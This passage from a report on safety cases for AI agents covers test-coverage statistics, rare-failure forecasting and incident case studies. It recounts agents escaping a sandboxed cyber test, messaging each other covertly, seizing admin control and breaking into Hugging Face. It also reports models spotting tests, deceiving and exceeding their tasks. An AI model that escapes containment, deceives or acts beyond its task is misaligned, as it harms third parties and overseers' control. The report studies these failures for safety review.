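Testers often cover every pair of values instead. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 28 × 25 = 700 pairs of values to cover. Every test sets all eight attributes and so covers 28 pairs at once. The maker needs at least 25 tests, because any two attributes have 25 combinations between them, and 45 are certainly enough. (A standard design covers all the pairs among six attributes in 25 tests. Let the seventh attribute copy the first and the eighth copy the second, and 20 more tests will supply the pairs that the copying missed.)

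Pairwise testing is very efficient if failures need only one or two conditions. For example, an agent might leak a letter whenever it reads a planted instruction and has permission to send email. But some failures need three conditions, such as a planted instruction, access to client files and a job that nobody checks. There are 7,000 such triples of values. Each test covers 56 of them, so the maker's 45 tests could reach 100% pairwise coverage and still cover at most 2,520 triples, or 36%.

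Some coverage measures don't even require testing pairs of parameter values. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues describe one for driving that considers each continuous parameter separately. With such a measure, a developer could get a full score without ever testing high speed in heavy rain.

Covering pairs also misses attributes that are missing from the ODD and differences within a value. "Invoice" might be one value of the data attribute, but a genuine invoice and a forged one are very different tests. If a pair occurs in only one or two tests, they will probably not reveal a failure that happens once in fifty attempts.

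### What a clean run of tests can show

How low a failure rate can the maker claim if it runs many tests and sees no failures? Suppose the agent fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to reject any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

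(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs, though it may well be far lower.

The rule also gives the number of tests needed to support a claim. To show that no more than one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong party, the maker needs about 30,000 clean tests. For one in a million, it needs about three million. Similar calculations have long troubled makers of self-driving cars. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reviews models that count failures either per trip or per mile, and reports that studies using either kind found that developers would have to drive enormous distances. It also describes a way to combine prior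 knowledge with evidence from failure-free driving while trying to avoid undue optimism.

The rule of three is easy to misuse because it assumes independent tests of the same system. If the maker wrote 50 invoices and made 20 small variations of each, it has 1,000 tests but perhaps only 50 independent ones, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/50, or 6%. Similarly, an automated auditor that holds hundreds of conversations from a few dozen seeds may have only a few dozen independent tests. If a test fails and the maker fixes the fault, the maker should strictly start counting again, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

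### Two teams, one list

To estimate how many hazards everyone has missed, the maker can borrow a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch more and count how many have marks.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, a second team finds 30 without seeing the first team's list, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 40 hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, then its 30 are half of a total of 60. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about ten remain unfound.

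This figure is rough. If the overlap had by chance been 15 instead of 20, the estimate would be 80. It also assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 100 hazards, but only a bookkeeper would think of 40 of them, and both teams consist of security engineers. One team finds 40 of the other 60 and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimate is still 60, which is correct for the hazards that security engineers can find but omits the bookkeeper's 40.

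Teams with similar training will usually make the estimate too low, which is one reason to be careful with agreement like that of the seven teams at the ammonia plant. Teams that divide the work make the estimate too high. If the security engineers look at attacks while a bookkeeper's team looks at accounting errors, they may have only five hazards in common, and the same formula gives an estimate of 240.

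The estimate also depends on which entries the reviewer counts as matching. One team may write "the agent pays a forged invoice" where the other writes "a supplier's mailbox is hacked". If the reviewer counts these as different hazards, and does the same with nine other matching pairs, the overlap falls from 20 to 10 and the estimate doubles to 120.

### Failures seen only once

The maker may have a record of test failures instead of two lists of hazards. Suppose it has recorded 500 failures and sorted them into types, and 12 types have occurred only once. How likely is the next failure to be of a new type?

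Of the 500 failures in the record, 12 are of a type that does not appear among the other 499. So a failure is of a type missing from the rest of the record roughly 2.4% of the time. This is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of types seen once divided by the number of observations.

The 2.4% is a share of failures, so turning it into a rate per job requires the overall failure rate. If the agent fails in one job in 200, a type of failure that the maker has never seen will occur in about 0.012% of jobs, or about 120 times in a million jobs.

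A related formula, by the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of types seen exactly once and the number seen exactly twice to estimate how many remain unseen. If 12 types were seen once and six were seen twice, the estimate is 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12 unseen types.

If all the rare types were equally rare, and each turned up λ times on average in a record of this length, the numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice should be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. With 12 types seen once and six seen twice, λ must be 1, so the number seen zero times should also be about 12. In reality, some types are much rarer than others and hardly appear in the record, so the true number is likely to be higher. The 12 given by Chao's formula is therefore a lower limit.

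Good–Turing can be useful even when testers have seen no failures at all. *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to software testing, counts different paths through a program in the way that ecologists count species. A crash that no test has yet caused must lie on a path that no test has yet taken, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. (*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about errors in general.)

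*STADS* gives the example of a week-long test in which a tool generated random inputs for a program that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the tool had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. By Chao's formula, the tool had found an estimated 78% of the paths it could ever reach, which implies a total of about 6,370. But after a week and 973 million inputs, it had found only 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

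The "lower limit" after 12 hours was probably almost 1,000 paths too high. One possible reason is that the tool chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones found, whereas the formula assumes random sampling. Red teams also build on earlier results when they follow up a promising attack. The estimates cover only paths that this tool could reach from its starting files, and another tool might reach different ones.

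### A check on road traffic

These estimates can seldom be checked, because nobody knows the true total. Celin (2019), in *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, found a way to check them with driving data. Celin divided the road around a car into 12 cells and recorded which of them contained other vehicles. With at most six other vehicles, there are exactly 2,510 possible arrangements. Celin then used three estimators related to Chao's formula to estimate this total from recorded traffic.

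The estimates were close when the data were nearly complete. The recordings contained 294 of the 299 arrangements of up to three vehicles, and the estimates of the total were 295, 306 and 307. With up to six vehicles, the recordings contained only 616 of the 2,510 arrangements, and the estimates ranged from 1,182 to 4,494.

The Good–Turing estimate for the same data would have been reassuring. Of 23,412 observations, 163 were of arrangements seen only once, so the chance that the next observation would show a new arrangement was about 0.7%. Yet the recordings lacked three-quarters of the possible arrangements. Both figures can be right because most of the missing arrangements are rare, and some may hardly ever occur. The 0.7% may be more relevant when a firm can repair the harm, but a reviewer should care more about what is in the missing three-quarters when the harm must never happen.

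Celin suggests watching how the estimates change as data come in. The number of arrangements seen once or twice was falling towards zero with up to three vehicles, but still rising with up to six. The maker of the office agent can apply this test without a formula. If the number of failure types seen only once rises with each month of the pilot, the list is far from complete.

### Attackers and arguments about categories

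These calculations all assume that future failures will arise in the same way as past ones. A fraudster breaks this assumption by looking for new ways to make the agent fail. Good–Turing might give a 2.4% chance that the next accidental failure is of a new type, but if fraudsters have been trying to get around the maker's fixes, the next successful fraud will very probably be new. For deliberate misuse, the amount of skilled effort an attack takes is more informative than how often random inputs cause a failure.

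The estimates also depend on how people classify failures. If a reviewer decides that six of the 12 types seen once are really examples of common types, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 2.4% to 1.2% and Chao's falls from 12 unseen types to three, without any new tests. The maker should therefore write down its classification rules before counting, and have a second person classify a sample. Raters in Google DeepMind's STAR study often disagreed about whether a chatbot had broken a rule, and agreeing on the type of failure is probably harder.

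### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Passing a test shows only that a model behaved well once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that it produces the bad behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly. A model that seems to refuse a prompt reliably may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Much of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers study how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

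They found a fairly regular pattern. Write the probability for the worst prompt as one in 10ᵏ. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, *k* shrinks by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 attempts (k = 4), and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000 (k = 3). The factor is ¾, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is k = 2.25, or about one in 180. For 100,000 prompts it is k = 1.69, or about one in 50. The maker would thus expect one of the 100,000 prompts to work about 2% of the time, without having tested more than 1,000. (The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities instead of using two points.)

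Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler statistical method did so in 72%. Their method also forecast fairly well whether a model would choose power-seeking answers when instructed to take an ordinary role, such as helping with sales or medicine, though only on multiple-choice questions.

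A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer that a problem will appear after release, but not to show that an error rate is below one in 10,000. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts resemble those in actual use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

Several papers from 2026 estimate the probability of rare events more directly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this matters because so many people use these models that events almost impossible to observe in testing will still happen after release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probabilities of individual rare events precisely and treats forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues as complementary.

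Some of the new methods concentrate computing effort where failure looks likely, then adjust the estimate to account for this. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) look at partly written answers and devote more of the sampling to those that seem to be heading towards the bad outcome. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often an agentic model fails on one fixed input. It points out that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs, which also applies to red teams.

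In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They sample prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe results, generate similar prompts from those, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the worst 10%, and 40% of the final group meets the threshold for a severe failure, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or one in 2,500. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts come from a mathematical procedure, not from users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

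These methods all need someone to define the bad behaviour first. They can therefore improve the evidence about a listed scenario, for example by estimating how often the agent obeys a planted instruction, but they cannot reveal a scenario missing from the list.

### Real use, and models that recognise tests

A developer can make its tests more realistic by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the new replies for misbehaviour. Because the researchers sampled the conversations at random, the share of bad replies was a forecast of the rate after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

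OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports mixed results from forecasting rates of misbehaviour. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates. Overall, these forecasts were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more useful where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in eight of 11 cases.

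The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers expected the model to use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but found this behaviour in 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real service. They calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

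Models can often recognise a test. Realistic inputs also help with this problem, which adding more ordinary tests cannot solve. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

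In tests designed to find misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, but there was some evidence that this reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more clean results give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate there rather than in real use.

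Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An unreleased agent with access to live systems might cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies. At first, a model acting as judge could usually tell the simulated sessions from real ones. It did no better than chance once the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to outside services. All the sessions came from OpenAI employees' coding work, so it is unclear how well this would work for agents that do other work, such as reading invoices.

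The maker of the office agent could replay jobs from its pilot in this way, but it would have far fewer records than OpenAI. Even OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The new product may also attract uses that do not appear in old records. The main study left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, both of which an office agent deals with.

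OpenAI and other developers usually cannot share private conversations with outside reviewers. Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough check on a chatbot. They caution that someone would still have to test whether public data work as well for agents.

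## Cases in which a scenario was missed or caught before release

After a serious failure, investigators can sometimes reconstruct how a scenario was left out of a safety review. The cases here range from a military aircraft to an AI model that its developer decided not to release. In most, someone had seen a sign of trouble beforehand.

### Nimrod: a hazard that was on the list

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of 1960s design, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. An independent review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably run into a bay on the right side of the aircraft and touched a duct carrying very hot air.

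The safety case listed this danger. BAE Systems, which did most of the work between 2001 and 2005, went through the aircraft zone by zone, and one entry covered the bay with the hot duct. But the company presented its work as complete when about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% "unclassified". A Ministry of Defence team then assessed the remaining hazards and rated the fire risk from the duct as "tolerable". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

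Warning signs had included dozens of fuel leaks a year across the fleet and a hot-air duct that burst in another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to check the safety case's entries.

This scenario was known but lacked adequate evidence, and a reviewer could have noticed that without any special method. The number of open entries would have been reason enough to send the document back. Comparing the "tolerable" rating with the record of leaks would have led the reviewer to the entry that mattered.

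### Tempe: pedestrians only at crossings

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road away from a marked crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Once it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking hard, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless stops.

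Uber relied on a human operator to handle the software's mistakes, but the operator was watching a video on a phone. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one the previous autumn, and it seldom checked recordings from the cameras facing its operators. Its self-driving division had no formal safety plan, let alone a safety case.

The software's designers had left out pedestrians who cross the road away from a marked crossing, although there was evidence at the site that people did this. Signs on the central strip directed pedestrians to the crossing about 110 metres away, and a city has little reason to put up such signs unless people cross there. The gap concerning the operator was different. Uber knew that it depended on the operator's attention, but it had poor evidence that operators paid attention when alone, at night, on a route they had driven many times.

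The changing classifications fit Ryan and McDermid's argument that a model learns a different domain from the one people describe. But the lack of allowance for people crossing elsewhere was a human design decision, and someone could have found it by reading the design.

### GPT-4o: a behaviour without a test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and on 2 May published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

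OpenAI's review before release included automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts, and a trial with a small share of users. None of the tests used in the release decision measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the test scores were good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

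OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. Its published rules for models prohibited it, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this known scenario into a test. OpenAI also wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in that kind of advice than in help with a spreadsheet formula.

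The trial with users was poor evidence because it had the same bias as the training. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then judged the result partly by whether users liked it, and people often like flattery. The only evidence without this bias was the experts' unease, which was not quantified.

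### When the test itself is the missing scenario

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models with some safeguards off, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test answers.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives an unusually full record of the warning signs:

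- **8 May:** An agent receives a task that it cannot complete without internet access, and tries to get round the block.
- **12–13 May:** Agents start leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service.
- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this around the same time.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test, but those on call advise that the run need not stop.
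- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. Staff discover that someone has taken administrator-level control of it and take it offline.
- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resume. Agents reach the internet again the next day.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July.

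OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It also describes the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description is less convincing, because agents had already faced impossible tasks and exchanged messages in May. By the end of June, the combination should not have been hard to imagine. One problem was that when OpenAI repaired the shared service in early July, the knowledge that agents were using it to communicate had not yet reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

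OpenAI had already listed the general hazard, and its network controls were partly meant to stop unauthorised connections to the outside. But it had underestimated the ways several agents together could bring the hazard about.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were connected, which neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, which the model then attacked. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the runs as they happened, would have helped reveal the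 problem sooner. It also explains that such a test might seem low-risk because everything inside it is supposed to be fictional.

That assumption probably made the scenario easy to overlook. Developers normally think of a test as a source of evidence about danger, so their lists of scenarios start with the product in a customer's hands. Here the agent's surroundings included other people's computers, and the people at risk were not customers. Even the maker of the office agent has a small version of this problem, because testers who let the agent email invented suppliers need to make sure the addresses don't belong to anyone.

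A second gap concerned the models' behaviour. In its September assessment, Anthropic identified two kinds of misalignment: the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of both, such as one model rationalising price-fixing in a simulated business. But Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

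When Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic warns against reading these as rates in ordinary use, because the software running the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Still, repeating the old tests thousands more times would probably have been the wrong remedy, because the failure was frequent under conditions that nobody had listed.

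Anthropic also made a choice resembling the GPT-4o decision before releasing Mythos 5. It trained one version with exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits, such as accepting a legitimate obstacle to a task, and another without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

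AISI, which tests other organisations' models for danger, missed much the same scenario as Anthropic and reported the incident in August. In a small number of runs, its agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI, unlike Anthropic, had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. AISI wanted them to have the tools that a real attacker would have.

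In March 2026, AISI introduced a set of tests for whether agents can escape from a closed environment, and in April it reported that an agent inside one had worked out which organisation was running it. Evaluators were therefore already measuring escape as an ability, but they seem to have been slower to treat it as a risk of running the tests.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, describes the response. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began to monitor runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. It then resumed most of the paused tests. Eleven days later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially since risks now appear while developers are still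 building a model. AISI wants to help industry develop better practices that could later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee goes further in its November report, which lists among the gaps in British arrangements the lack of controls on training and internal use and the lack of "enforceable containment".

No safety case for release would have closed this gap. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack the test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Every claim about the released product could therefore have been true while the prototype was inside another company's servers. The dispute over the EU's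 research exemption matters for the same reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, now sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company has also written guidelines for safety cases in training, which the next section covers.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: caught in time

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

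Both problems would matter to the office agent's customers. The agent might report that it had checked a supplier's new bank details when it hadn't, or look for another way to pay after the software refused the payment.

OpenAI already had tests for behaviour of this kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the preceding model, covers whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users, exploits a planted shortcut in difficult cybersecurity tasks, and communicates with other agents when it should not. The last two closely resemble what happened in July. The incident probably prompted at least some of these tests, or gave their results more weight.

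With GPT-4o in 2025, a few testers felt uneasy about the model, but its scores were good. In 2026 the scores themselves fell, and it is much easier to delay a launch over a measured decline than over a colleague's unease. The tests may not fully explain the delay, however, since a summer of incidents had also made it far more embarrassing to release a model that exceeded its instructions.

It is also hard to tell how serious a weakness had to be for OpenAI to withhold a model. On the day OpenAI's decision became public, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models. OpenAI had therefore released one model with a known weakness of this sort but withheld its successor. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as stronger safeguards around the first model or a larger decline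 in the second. Jackson objects that a private company should not be making this decision at all. A reviewer can add the narrower objection that catching this problem shows the test could detect it, but does not show that the company would have acted on a slightly smaller one.

### Would the methods have listed these scenarios?

The table gives a judgement on whether each method would plausibly have listed the scenario. "Risk list" means the list of severe risks in a frontier safety framework, or the nearest equivalent for an aircraft or car.

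| Case | ODD | STPA | Risk list | Wider red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Perhaps, under mid-air refuelling | Probably | Only as "fire" | Probably, given access to the bay |
| Tempe | Yes, if it described where people cross | Probably | Only as "fatal collision" | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Perhaps, under personal advice | Probably, through user ratings | No | Partly: testers sensed a problem |
| Test environments, 2026 | Only if it covered testing | Yes, if the diagram included the test set-up | Partly, under cyber risk or loss of control | Yes, if the target was the test environment |
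| GPT-6.1 Astra | Perhaps, as limits on tools and tasks | Probably | No threshold for deception | Probably |

A better way of listing hazards would have made little difference for the Nimrod, because the hazard was already on the list. The project lacked a requirement like the one at Yucca Mountain, where analysts had to give a written technical basis for every exclusion. Under that requirement, the hazard's "Tolerable" rating would have been hard to defend given the leak records.

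An ODD might have caught the Tempe scenario, but only if the engineers writing it had observed a real road. Otherwise, they could easily have written "pedestrians at crossings" and considered the attribute complete. Comparing the description with a few days of recorded traffic, as Glasmacher and colleagues did at German junctions, would have been more reliable. A red team could have found the failure on a closed track by having someone push a dummy with a bicycle across the car's path.

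STPA could plausibly have caught the sycophancy problem in GPT-4o. An analyst would diagram users' ratings as feedback to the developer and ask how this feedback could mislead it. One fairly obvious answer is that users rate flattery highly. The risk lists of the time would not have helped, since they covered catastrophes very different from sycophancy. More red teaming might not have helped either, because the experts had already sensed the problem but the developer gave their judgement too little weight.

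STPA gets its best result on the test environments. "Staff stop the run" is a control action, and in the third step the analyst first considers what happens if staff do not stop it. A year earlier, Mylius had described a case similar to the 27 June decision, in which a shutdown was delayed because of an urgent project rather than a judgement that the run could continue. However, Mylius's agent was working inside the company. An analyst whose diagram showed only the product and its customers would have had no arrow for stopping a test.

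Frontier safety frameworks do worst in the table. This is partly unfair, because their lists are only the starting point for threat modelling. Cyberattacks and loss of control were familiar risks by 2026, but developers mainly used tests to find out whether a model could cause such harm once released. The lists did not prompt them to ask whether it could do so during the test.

### Hindsight and missing cases

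Anyone who fills in such a table already knows the answers, which makes every method look better than it is. An analyst who knows about the hot duct will find it with any method. At the time, the hot duct was one entry among many, and people may not test every scenario on a long list.

Warning signs are also easier to recognize in hindsight. Suppose a company receives 400 security alarms a year from its test environments, and two of them precede a serious escape. Those two look unmistakable afterward, but on the day each looks like the other 398. This is a reason not to think the person on call was foolish, but it does not settle what they should have done. Pausing one test for a day does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, so it could make sense to pause for all 400 alarms.

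It would be fairer to give analysts only the documents that existed before each failure, without telling them what happened, and count how many list the scenario. That would be difficult for famous accidents. Developers could instead have several teams analyse a new product, seal their lists of scenarios before release, and compare them with the incidents of the following year.

Published failures are also an unrepresentative sample. Investigators had the authority to examine the Nimrod and Tempe cases because people had died. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the main accounts of their own incidents, and such accounts can change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. METR is now conducting an independent investigation.

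Many failures probably never come to light, and a company that never searches for them might look safer because it has none to report. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first account had not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and its first search missed a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

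Scenarios caught before release are even harder to count than missed ones, because a developer that removes a dangerous permission after a hazard analysis has no reason to announce it, and the public may never hear about a shelved model. These cases therefore cannot show which kind of gap is most common or which method prevents the most harm. They may also exaggerate how often someone knew about a problem beforehand, because failures that followed ignored warnings make longer and more interesting reports than failures that surprised everyone.

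The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as another gap in the British arrangements. A reporting duty would produce a less selective record of failures if it covered near misses and incidents during testing. The record would still leave out most scenarios that reviewers had caught.

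## Review procedures that look for omissions

A reviewer usually starts with the developer's finished document, and can spend weeks checking the evidence for its claims without having any reason to think about a hazard the developer never thought of. Safety engineers have proposed several procedures for finding such omissions. Only one, the search for defeaters, appears to have a published trial on a frontier safety case. Support for the others comes mostly from argument and from experience in older industries.

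### Why readers overlook what is absent

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each branch, including one for "all other problems", would be the cause. Some people saw a version without major branches such as the ignition system. They should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. A safety case that covers five hazards well may likewise look almost complete when five more are missing.

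Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, affects the people who write a safety case. They set out to show that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) suggests basing the argument on a hazard analysis, because analysts who use FMEA, fault trees or STPA set out to show that hazards exist. This is sensible, but the paper only argues that the approach reduces the bias and does not measure whether it does.

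Reviewing is also slow. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores automating the work, reviewers mostly do it by hand and may need "industrial archaeology" to find the arguments and evidence in the documents. Time spent reconstructing an argument leaves less time to look for what it omits.

At worst, the safety case becomes what the review of the Nimrod accident called "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believed. The evidence comes from accident investigations and expert opinion, which show that this happens but not how often.

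### Greenblatt's objection

Some researchers think that writing a safety case can bias a company's staff before any reviewer sees it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, argues that AI companies should publish risk reports instead. A risk report compiles the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a company's AI poses now and in the near future, and discusses the biggest problems with the company's practices. Greenblatt expects that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, meaning that they would become worse judges of the risk because their task was to argue that the model is safe. The paper's Alignment Forum page also includes the concern that staff would be less likely to look for evidence of risk.

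Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 framework for catastrophic risks, takes nearly the opposite view in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a survey of expert opinion. Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. For example, working on them drew Clymer's attention to failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen after release. Clymer still prefers risk reports for public transparency in the near term, because safety cases take more work and it is harder to win political support for them.

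Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing paper safety, which safety engineers have criticised for years. A proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, while people can still change the design. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions at every stage, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in testing.

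The reply is right about how engineers ought to use safety cases, but Greenblatt's objection is about what people will do in practice. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry that had used the method for years. A risk report wouldn't prevent omissions either, because a company can't include a hazard it has never thought of. A company could also write both, as the Alignment Forum page suggests, by including a safety case in the risk report and criticising it there.

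### Writing a list before reading the developer's

If seeing the safety case's list of hazards makes it harder to notice what is missing, the reviewer should write their own list first. The reviewer needs a description of the product, its tools, permissions and likely customers, but nothing from the safety case. The reviewer lists hazards using STPA or any other method, then gives a dated copy to someone else so that nobody can change it later.

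The reviewer and developer then compare their lists and agree which entries describe the same hazard. For each hazard that only the reviewer listed, the developer can show where the safety case deals with it, produce the recorded reason for setting it aside, or admit that nobody had considered it.

Suppose the reviewer of the office agent asks a bookkeeper to spend an afternoon listing hazards, and the bookkeeper comes up with seven. The developer also listed seven, but set two of them aside during screening.

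| Developer's list | Bookkeeper's list | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
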